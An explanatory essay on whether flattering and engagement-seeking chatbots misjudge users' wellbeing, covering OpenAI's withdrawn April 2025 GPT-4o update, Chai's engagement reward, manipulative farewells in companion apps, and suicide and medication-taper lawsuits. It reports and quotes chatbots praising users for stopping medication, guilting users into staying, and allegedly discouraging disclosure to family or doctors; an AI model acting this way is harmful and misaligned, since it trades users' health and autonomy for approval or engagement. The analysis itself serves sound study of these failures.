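# Do flattering and engagement-seeking chatbots misread what is good for their users?

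## What it would mean for a chatbot to misread a user's wellbeing

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. People consult them about health, love, work and grief. A common complaint is that chatbots flatter users by praising weak writing, taking their side in quarrels and sometimes endorsing plans that could harm them. Researchers call this sycophancy. Another complaint is that some chatbots keep people talking for longer than is good for them. Both complaints raise the question of whether chatbots misjudge what is good for a person, or judge it correctly but act otherwise because of their training.

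Take an invented exchange. A user writes that two weeks ago they stopped taking the tablets their psychiatrist prescribed, that they feel wonderful, and that they would like some support. The assistant replies that it is proud of them, that trusting your own body takes courage, and that they deserve to feel this good. (Users reported replies much like this one from ChatGPT after an update of April 2025, which its developer, OpenAI, withdrew within days.)

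The reply may not be wrong, since some people stop a medicine on their doctor's advice or because the side effects were worse than the illness. But the user has not said which medicine it was, what it was for or whether the psychiatrist knows, and in some conditions a sudden lift in mood is a warning sign. A sensible friend would ask about these things, and there are at least four possible explanations for why the assistant did not.

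### Four explanations of one reply

The model's concept of what is good for a person may itself be wrong. It might equate doing well with feeling good. If so, the error would probably appear even when the model has nobody to please. If a researcher described a stranger who had stopped taking her tablets and felt wonderful, and asked how her life was likely to go, the model would probably get it wrong. It would probably also give a high mark to a reply that applauded her for stopping, if asked to grade one.

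The model may instead have a sound idea of wellbeing but fail to detect that it applies to this user now. If so, its replies should improve as the relevant facts become more obvious. If the user adds that the drug was lithium, that they have been in hospital twice and that they have hardly slept since Tuesday, the model should stop praising them, even though they want praise as much as before. The same model should do worse when those facts are scattered across a long conversation.

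A model could also have the right idea of what is good for the user, and all the relevant facts, and still write a reply that follows something else, such as the user's evident wish for applause. This is a failure to act on knowledge. A model with this problem would condemn the reply when a researcher shows it the transcript, but write the same reply when a user asks. Its answers would also change with what the user seems to want, even when the facts are the same. Someone who writes "I've stopped my tablets and my sister is worried, is she right?" would get more caution than someone who reports the same facts and asks for support.

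The remaining explanation is an error in the training target. The developer rewarded or measured something other than wellbeing, and the model became good at that. If this is right, a copy saved before training on that target should give less praise, and so should a copy trained on a different reward. Unrelated models trained on the same reward should develop the same tendency.

An error in the training target has to act by changing something in the model, so it does not compete with the other three errors as an explanation in the way they compete with one another. It could teach the model that feeling good is the same as doing well, make it worse at noticing warning signs, or change only its replies and leave its judgement intact. Evidence that the developer rewarded the wrong thing therefore explains why the model changed, but does not establish which of these changes occurred.

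The tests can also fail to distinguish a failure to act on knowledge from an error of detection. Suppose a researcher asks the assistant whether stopping the tablets could be dangerous, and it answers yes. The assistant may have recognized the danger earlier and failed to act on it, or it may have missed the danger until the question drew its attention to it. A better test would keep the facts and their prominence constant and vary only what the user seems to want to hear.

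*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a reply to a factual question as sycophantic agreement when it repeats the user's incorrect claim. The paper analyzes only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance is not mistaken for sycophancy. The medication case has no agreed correct answer. The nearest substitutes are a clinician's judgment and the model's own judgment in a neutral setting, and the two may differ.

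### How a chat model is made

Each of these errors could enter at a different stage of a model's development, so it helps to know the order of the stages.

Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The writing is likely to include patient leaflets, psychiatry textbooks and memoirs of relapse, as well as forum threads in which strangers encourage one another to stop taking their medication. To predict all of this well, the network has to learn a good deal about what happens to people who stop. Nothing at this stage makes it favour the leaflets over the forum threads, since its task is to continue whatever text it is given.

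Developers next fine-tune the network on conversations, written or selected by people, in which an assistant answers well. The network learns to produce similar replies, so it now answers questions that it might previously have continued with more questions.

Then developers apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Its score for a reply is the reward signal, and developers adjust the chat model to make high-scoring replies more likely. They can also build reward signals from users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up. Post-training refers to all training after text prediction.

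At this last stage, raters and users supply approval, an immediate favourable reaction to a reply. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them over time. The user who has stopped the tablets can press the thumbs-up tonight, but if they relapse in six weeks, nothing in the procedure as described uses the relapse to update the reward model.

Most specialists blame sycophancy on this stage. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 researchers who work on sycophancy or related subjects. Of these, 88.7% agreed that RLHF or similar preference learning is the primary cause, and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic replies. This is informed opinion, and 47 of the 106 had written papers that the same study reviewed. It also concerns mostly the training target, since a researcher could agree with both statements and have no view on whether the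 trained model misjudges what is good for the user.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Early experiments studied sycophancy about facts, as when a model agrees with a user who says that Nice is the capital of France. Social sycophancy concerns the user's conduct and self-image. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases its account on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the image of oneself that a person wants to keep up in company. A reply can preserve face by affirming that image or by sparing the person correction and imposition, and it is sycophantic when it does so to excess. In one example, a user found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. OpenAI's GPT-4o commended the user's intention to clean up, while a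 human respondent pointed out that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. The medication reply preserves face in both ways, since it praises the user's courage and spares them an awkward question about the psychiatrist.

Researchers disagree about where "excess" begins. The ELEPHANT test (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to flag features such as validation of the user's feelings and acceptance of the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the validation scorer responds to any acknowledgement of feeling, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. For example, the reply "I'm glad you're feeling better; does your psychiatrist know?" would be flagged for its first five words. However, Cheng, Yu and colleagues compare the scores with how often human advisers show the same features, so a single flag does not establish that a chatbot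 is validating users to excess.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, use a different test for sycophancy. They require a cue from the user, a shift in the reply towards that cue, and a resulting loss of what they call epistemic integrity, which includes factual grounding, scrutiny of premises and proper caveats. Warmth alone does not qualify. The applause is sycophantic by this test because the chatbot accepts without examination that stopping was a good idea, but the warm reply with a question attached is not.

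In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 94.3% of respondents called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours were sycophantic. They rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and agreement between individual raters was poor (an intraclass correlation of 0.184, where 1 is perfect). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, and language that conveys deference only 0.21. Benchmark rankings also differ. SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered, while ELEPHANT ranked Gemini the least. A claim that a model has become "less sycophantic" therefore means little unless we know which behaviour the developer measured.

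Some researchers would drop the word "sycophancy". *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that sycophants seek personal advantage, whereas language models have no interests or social goals. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, none of which measures how users perceive the replies. They suggest calling such results "agreeableness bias" instead. Ye and colleagues keep "sycophancy" as the name for a pattern in a model's output and assume no motive behind it, which seems enough to answer the objection that models have no interests.

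The definitions also differ in a way that bears more directly on wellbeing. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects earlier descriptions of sycophancy, including two from AI researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI safety, describes sycophants as doing anything to make you "short-term happy", regardless of the consequences. Sharma and colleagues describe a sycophantic model as one that favours the user's beliefs over the truth. The applauding assistant asserted almost nothing that anyone could check, so it is hard to show that it was sycophantic in Sharma's sense. It is easy to show that it was in Cotra's, provided one can say what the user's longer-term good is.

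Engagement optimization means training or designing a product to increase how long, how often or how intensely people use it. It often occurs together with flattery, but each can occur alone. An app can make it awkward to say goodbye without flattering the user, and an assistant can flatter a user in one line and end the conversation there. Approval and engagement are also different training targets. A developer may sincerely believe that thumbs-up ratings measure how much a product helps people, but it is harder to believe that about minutes of use.

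### Three accounts of wellbeing

None of this settles what makes something good for a user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines wellbeing in the usual way, as how well a person's life is going for that person, and notes that it can be assessed at a particular time or across a whole life. Philosophers generally sort theories of wellbeing into the three kinds that Parfit (1984) distinguished in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*.

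Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so they count the user's wonderful fortnight as a gain. But the balance also includes the rest of the user's life, and two good weeks followed by six months of depression are a net loss. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked while you lay plugged into it. Many people would refuse, apparently because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them. The same worry applies to the user's elation if it rests on a delusion.

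Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. If only present desires count, the user wants to be off the tablets and to be applauded, and the assistant has given them what they want. Parfit argues against simply adding up satisfied desires by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves you each morning with a very strong desire for another injection, which you can always satisfy. The total rises every day, yet it is hard to believe that whoever addicted you did you a favour. An app that creates a daily craving to open it, and then satisfies the craving, has much the same structure. Parfit prefers to count global desires, those about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. The question is then whether the user, looking over their life, would rather live it with the medication or without. Some would choose to go without. Parfit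 recalls that Freud, near death, refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric, and people do give up medicines that blunt them. Another version of the theory counts what the person would want if fully informed, and the assistant has not found out what this user knows.

On an objective list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's examples include knowledge and rational activity, and his list of bad things includes being deceived. Health is a natural addition. If it is included, stopping may be bad for the user however it feels, and praise that leaves them with a false picture of the risk is bad for them too. Autonomy can also go on the list, so that deciding for oneself has some value even when the decision is poor. This helps answer the common complaint that such lists are élitist, as does the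 fact that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a view about what is good for people does not by itself justify interfering with them.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, describes these theories and perfectionism, on which the good life lies in exercising human capacities well, without choosing among them. The choice matters little in the medication case, because all three accounts, applied over a whole life, give the assistant a reason to ask questions before it applauds. Only versions that consider just present pleasure or present desire favour the reply as it stands. So if a conceptual error lies behind the reply, the model is most likely mistaking what is good for the user in the moment for what is good over their whole life.

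The accounts of wellbeing sometimes disagree. A user who resembles Freud might have thought the matter through with a doctor and accepted relapse for the sake of a clear head. A hedonist may call stopping the medication a mistake, while a desire theorist says it gives the user a better life. Nobody can say that the model misread this user without choosing between the accounts.

### Two senses of having a concept

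Saying that a chatbot has the wrong concept of wellbeing assumes that a machine can have concepts, and "having a concept" can mean two things. In one sense, a model has the concept of wellbeing if it can explain what wellbeing is, correctly classify unfamiliar cases as well as textbook ones, and recognize that the applauding reply is bad. A researcher can test this by asking the model. In the other sense, the concept has to guide what the model does, so that it replies differently when a user's wellbeing is at stake, even if nobody has raised the subject. To test this, a researcher has to observe how the model behaves when no one is asking it to judge.

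People can know what is good without acting on it. A doctor who smokes can lecture on lung cancer, and we readily say she knows smoking is bad for her. But we would hesitate more to say that a man understands kindness if he can define it and recognize it in films but has not done a kind thing in forty years.

A model might praise a user and then, in a fresh conversation, condemn the same praise. If having the concept of wellbeing means being able to classify replies as good or bad for the user, this model has the concept but fails to act on what it knows. If it means being guided by the concept, the model lacks it or applies it only some of the time, and a critic could fairly say that it misunderstands wellbeing. To that extent, the dispute is about what counts as having the concept. A model that also failed to classify the replies correctly would misunderstand wellbeing in both senses, and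 would probably need a different repair. Better examples might help that model tell good replies from bad ones, but they would do less for a model that already can, if the reward still favours praise.

Besides questioning a chatbot and observing its behavior, researchers can use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to test whether some piece of information is present there, such as that the user is at risk. A positive result would show that the information was available inside the network while it produced the praise, but not that the network used it in the reply.

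## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

Over a few days in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT users posted real replies similar to the invented one about the tablets. OpenAI admitted the failure and promised fixes in a short post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A second post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described how the company trains and tests its models and where it thought this update had gone wrong. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from these two posts, and so from the company that made the mistake. Newspapers later added details from its employees.

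### From rollout to rollback

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began rolling out an updated version on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better handling of memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responds.

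Users complained right away that the updated model flattered them absurdly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Altman first conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for praising excessively) and by 28 April was calling it "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring usage and feedback. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions for every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

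In its April post, OpenAI called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable". In May it wrote that the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and it mentioned risks to mental health. Encouraging someone to act on an impulse can do more harm than overpraising their poem, because it can change what they do the next day.

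The best-known examples come from users' posts. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (Gerken, BBC) describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT they had decided to come off their medication. By the user's account, it replied: "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on the case. Another user claimed to have saved a toaster by steering a runaway trolley into several animals, and ChatGPT praised them for prioritising "what mattered most to you in the moment". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the developer Willison (2025), highlights a reply to someone who proposed selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius and, according to the user, advised investing $30,000 in it.

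These are screenshots and recollections, and several of the prompts were jokes or traps. The most alarming exchange to circulate began with an example prompt that a commentary account on X had written, as VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy and flattery* makes clear. The speaker in the prompt claimed to have stopped their medication and left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT's reply included "good for you". An editor at The Verge got a more measured answer to the same text, according to a copy of that outlet's report on TechYes. A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, and they depend on saved memories, user settings and the model version. The screenshots therefore establish that the model could produce such replies, but they are little evidence of how often it did.

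### The cause OpenAI gave

OpenAI scores each reply with several reward signals at once, rather than the single score described in simple accounts of RLHF. According to OpenAI, these signals include whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, and training favours the replies with the best overall score.

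When the signals conflict, their weights determine which reply the model learns to give. Suppose one signal lowers the score of a reply that praises a user for stopping their tablets, because it skips the obvious questions, while another raises the score because users enjoy praise. If the first signal has enough weight, the model learns to ask those questions. If the developer then adds more signals that favour praise, the first signal makes up a smaller share of the total, and the praising reply can score higher even if nobody at the company decided that praise was good for users.

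OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI still considers this data often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it concedes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory may also have made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

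OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, is more definite. It reports that OpenAI's teams identified "the culprit" as the excessive weight they had given to exchanges that users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but they call for different repairs. OpenAI could fix damage caused by the thumbs data alone by reducing that data's weight, but testing each change separately would miss damage caused by the combination, however good the tests were.

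Training on approval probably began before April. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward before, despite collecting it for years, but the company's April post had described such ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. Other forms of approval had certainly shaped GPT-4o already. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report of February 2026, describes researchers showing users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and training updates to GPT-4o on their choices. When OpenAI introduced one update in August 2024, it gave little explanation beyond saying that users tended to prefer it.

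Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, trace GPT-4o's sycophancy partly to an internal shift from professionals' evaluations of its replies towards one-click feedback from users. The user who asked for support and got the reply about the tablets would be rating a compliment, while a professional would have no stake in the praise and might well wonder about a relapse.

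### What the checks showed

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch, starting with offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts before any user sees it. These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results "generally looked good". None of the tests that OpenAI required before deployment measured sycophancy, although its models were supposed to avoid it under the Model Spec. The company was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not yet made this part of its launch process. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, concludes that the company therefore did not know that its model was departing from its stated goals. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, he also asks what sycophancy tests would have shown. Such tests were feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022, according to Hill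 and Valentino-DeVries.

The safety evaluations looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested how its models answer high-stakes questions, for instance about suicide or health. Both kinds of test could miss the user who has stopped taking their tablets, because that user means no harm and has announced what they take to be good news rather than asked about their health.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI had just trained it with an extra reward for being liked, so a good result was to be expected whether or not the replies helped anyone. A test that measures approval can hardly reveal that training has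 pushed a model too far toward winning it. Patterns of use are a slightly more independent measure, though people may return to a flattering chatbot as readily as to one that gives good advice.

The people who tried the model by hand came closest to noticing the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company weighed these impressions against good results from its evaluations and an A/B test, and launched the update because users had responded well. In May it described that decision as "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches even when the metrics are good.

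Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers narrowed many candidate versions to a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version called HH internally performed best in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language.

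Accounts conflict on how much warning OpenAI had. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and the article places this before the launch. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Perhaps people discussed it in the channel but never recorded it as a formal finding. If the employees are right, though, the company had a more specific warning than a sense that something was off.

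The reporting shows that by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, that HH did well on it, and that the company gave performance metrics more weight than its testers' doubts. This is a form of engagement optimization, because OpenAI used a measure of engagement to choose which model to release. The reporting does not show that OpenAI used return rates as a reward signal in training, or that anyone chose HH believing it would harm people. The company's spokeswoman told the Times that users who return show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That inference is weaker for a chatbot that tells people they are geniuses than for a spreadsheet, because people may return for the flattery.

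The version that OpenAI restored, a late-March update that employees called GG, was still sycophantic, according to To Vima and to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Altman's complaint about the last couple of updates covered it too. OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced", which may be true compared with HH. According to the Times, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

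### Sorting the facts under the four explanations

An error in the training target is the best supported of the four explanations. OpenAI says that it added a reward for approval and that this probably pushed the model towards agreement. The rollback is also a crude test of this explanation. If the reward increased flattery, the version from before the change should flatter less, and OpenAI says it did. But the two versions also differed in other ways, including their data and their handling of memory. And GG was already sycophantic without the April changes. The thumbs ratings may explain why flattery jumped in April, but something earlier must explain why there was already so much in March. The millions of paired choices are an obvious candidate.

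On 29 April OpenAI proposed its first replacement target, promising to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". This would be an improvement, because a user who relapses in six weeks may by then resent the chatbot's praise. But long-term satisfaction is still a favourable reaction rather than wellbeing, and a user who has come to depend on daily praise might go on reporting satisfaction for years.

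The bad target's effect on the model's judgement is much less clear. OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous", probably to describe how they came across. Taken literally, "disingenuous" implies that the model failed to act on something it knew, but OpenAI offered no evidence about what the model knew.

The Sunday patch is better evidence. It changed the model's instructions but not the trained network, and OpenAI says it was meant to remove much of the negative impact quickly. If the replies improved, the same network could do better with different instructions, which would be surprising if it had no sound idea of what is good for a user. But an instruction to flatter less may simply have produced fewer compliments and no more concern for users. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, argued that training had built the flattery into the network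 and that prompting could not simply switch it off, and OpenAI did replace the model within two days of patching it.

The safety tests also suggest that the April model's concept of what is good for users was not wholly mistaken. OpenAI runs its A/B tests only after its safety checks, so the model had presumably given acceptable answers to direct questions about health and suicide. If so, it could still identify many dangers when asked about them. But the tests don't show whether it failed to detect danger in other conversations or detected it and failed to act on it.

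The warning signs in the prompt about radio signals were about as plain as they could be, which makes it harder to believe that GPT-4o failed to detect them. The Verge editor's result adds to this doubt, since GPT-4o evidently could respond sensibly to the same words. But the comparison is between one screenshot and one retry, and nobody knows whether the same version of the model, with the same system prompt, produced both.

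Some replies suggest an error of concept. They read as if feeling good now were all that counted, and the praise for saving the toaster came close to stating this. But a model with the right concept can write such replies too. The obvious test would have been to show the April model its own replies in a fresh conversation and ask whether they were good for the user. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports such a test. Outsiders had only a few days to run one, and they may not have had proper access. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that developers could not reach the new version through the API, which lets outside programs send prompts to a model, but The Decoder wrote that an API address still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. If Neowin was right, researchers could question the April version only inside ChatGPT, where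 OpenAI's own instructions came before every prompt. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether on 13 February 2026.

OpenAI's two posts omit most of the information needed to check its explanation. OpenAI does not give the weights of the reward signals before or after the update, so an outsider cannot tell whether the thumbs data had a large influence or was a small addition to a mixture that already favoured approval. It does not identify the primary reward signal that had held sycophancy in check, which could have come from professional raters, another model applying the Model Spec, or something else. It also does not say how many ratings went into the new signal, which users supplied them, or whether it filtered out ratings for replies on matters such as medication. It describes the A/B test results without numbers. Finally, OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the thumbs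 data while keeping everything else the same, which would be the most direct way to find out whether that data caused the sycophancy.

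## Companion apps, long conversations and the harms reported

OpenAI used return visits to help choose between versions of GPT-4o. Chai Research went further and made engagement the reward. Chai runs a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or character rather than as a tool. In 2023 its researchers described how they got the app to keep people talking.

### Engagement as a reward

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often. Paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive, so the researchers took their labels from what users already did in the app. They trained a reward model on millions of replies, each with the conversation that led up to it. The version that improved retention most scored each reply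 by the estimated probability, given the conversation so far, that the user would send at least two more messages and not press the button to regenerate the reply.

The chat model was not trained on these scores. It was a fairly small network that the company had fine-tuned on novels, because ordinary dialogue data made it dull. It wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. This shifted the replies users saw towards those that kept them in the app, without changing whatever the model had learned about what is good for people. An error in the training target can evidently change a product's behaviour without affecting the chat model's judgement.

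The method worked. In a thirty-day trial on new users, the combined reward made conversations 16.8% longer than in a comparison group without it and raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 30.3%. In shorter trials with more training data, conversations grew by about half. (The abstract claims up to 70%, but the highest figure in the body of the paper is 54%, part of which came from swapping in a different chat model.)

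The researchers also tested each half of the reward separately. Rewarding only the prediction that the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 23.6% but raised retention by just 12.1%. Rewarding only the prediction that the user would not ask for another reply lengthened them by 3.6% and raised retention by 24.7%. Extending a conversation is therefore a different target from having the user return next month. User approval is a third target. Users gave the full four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings made no clear difference to conversation length.

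None of these targets measures wellbeing. A user who talks to a character until three in the morning and misses work the next day counts as a success, and quite possibly as a retained customer too. If a user says goodnight, the character says goodnight back and the user closes the app, the training data counts that polite reply as a failure because no more messages follow. A reply that draws the user back for two more messages counts as a success. The reward therefore favours clingy characters even if nobody at the company wants them.

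### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for such replies. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was over half among the most engaged users. They then sent 200 farewells to each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o simulated the users, making small talk for four messages before the researchers sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now" and classified the app's reply.

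Five of the apps answered with what the researchers call emotional manipulation in 37.4% of cases. PolyBuzz did so in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs as a wellness product, did so in none of its 200. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six categories, which overlap slightly:

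- The user is leaving too soon (34%).
- Leaving will hurt the chatbot, as in "I exist solely for you" (21%).
- The user owes an answer to a question (20%).
- Something worth staying for is about to come (16%).
- The chatbot physically restrains the user, for instance by grabbing an arm in the story (13%).
- The conversation carries on as if the user had not said goodbye (3%).

In each of these exchanges, the user had just told the system explicitly that they were leaving. Only the last category of replies looks like a failure to notice. "You're leaving already?" makes sense only as an answer to a goodbye, so a failure to detect the user's wish to leave can explain very few of the replies.

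It is harder to say why the apps tried to keep users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues point to design intent, and the contrast with Flourish fits that explanation. But on three of the apps they picked popular characters at random, and a character may beg users to stay because someone wrote it to be possessive. Chai also fits poorly, since it is the only company here with a published engagement reward and had the lowest rate of the five, although its system may have changed a good deal in the two years between the papers. The study compared replies, not training methods, so it can't separate the effect of a reward from that of a character description or training on novels.

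Manipulative farewells do keep people chatting. In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for fifteen minutes with a bot that the researchers had built, said goodbye, and got either a plain farewell or a manipulative one. They sent an average of 0.23 further messages after the plain farewell and 3.60 after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of the continued chats, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Those extra minutes would have little value on a hedonist account of well-being, and even less on a desire account.

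### Two deaths and two kinds of product

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Movieguide's *Google, Character.AI to Settle Wrongful Death Suit* quotes the complaint, which accused the companies of engineering a "harmful dependency" and of failing to offer help or tell his parents when he expressed suicidal thoughts. If he expressed them to the chatbot, the conversation contained a warning. Other messages were much less clear. In one, he asked a character based on *Game of Thrones* what it would think if he could come home right now, and it urged him to. Taken alone, this reads like a love story, and a system would need the earlier messages to detect any danger in it.

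No jury heard the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the federal court in Florida dismissed the lawsuit, leaving 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the documents did not disclose the terms and that the companies were also settling suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

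Some experts blame the basic design of chatbots for such attachments. Fortune (2026) lists their human-like manner, their capacity for long conversations and their memory for personal details. ChatGPT has all three, though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. Customers come to Chai or Character.AI for the relationship, and the business depends on long conversations. People usually come to ChatGPT to get something done, though some drift into confiding in it. Lawyers for the families reject this distinction. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page about another of the suits, claims that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to mirror users' emotions and to follow up in order to prolong engagement. The reporting on the April update does not make so strong a claim.

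Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Adam first used ChatGPT for homework. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, whose authors advised the family's lawyers, ChatGPT later discouraged him from confiding in his family, mentioned suicide six times as often as he did, and kept asking follow-up questions while self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and that the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025).

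OpenAI disputes this. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company argues that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years and had sought advice elsewhere, that he misled ChatGPT about why he was asking, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times.

The two sides agree on almost nothing except that some part of the system detected the danger. The referrals are stronger evidence about the chat model than the flags, because they appeared in its replies, while a separate classifier can flag an account without passing anything to the chat model. If OpenAI is right about the referrals, ChatGPT responded to the risk repeatedly and the conversation still went on for months. That looks like a failure to act on knowledge, though a model can also produce a helpline number by rote when certain words appear, with little grasp of how the person is doing.

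No court had settled the dispute by December 2026. A judge's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the California suits over ChatGPT, and on 1 December The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated cases before Judge Ethan Schulman. The families argue that ChatGPT is a product with a defective design, while OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would free it from the stricter standards of product liability.

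### Two later suits

One of the newer lawsuits closely resembles the invented exchange about the tablets. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. She was about to lose her job and worried that her anti-seizure medicine was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing it. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. She died in February, and the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued on 27 October, and no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model involved was no longer available.

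The invented user left out the name of the drug and the reason for taking it. Wan gave the chatbot far more information. As her dose fell, she described confusion, lost time and other symptoms like those of her earlier seizures. She wasn't simply seeking approval. The New York Times, which reviewed her chat history, found that she had voiced concern about the plan at least 158 times. A model might have failed to connect each symptom to the medicine, which would still be an error of detection, but she had given it most of the information it needed to make the connection.

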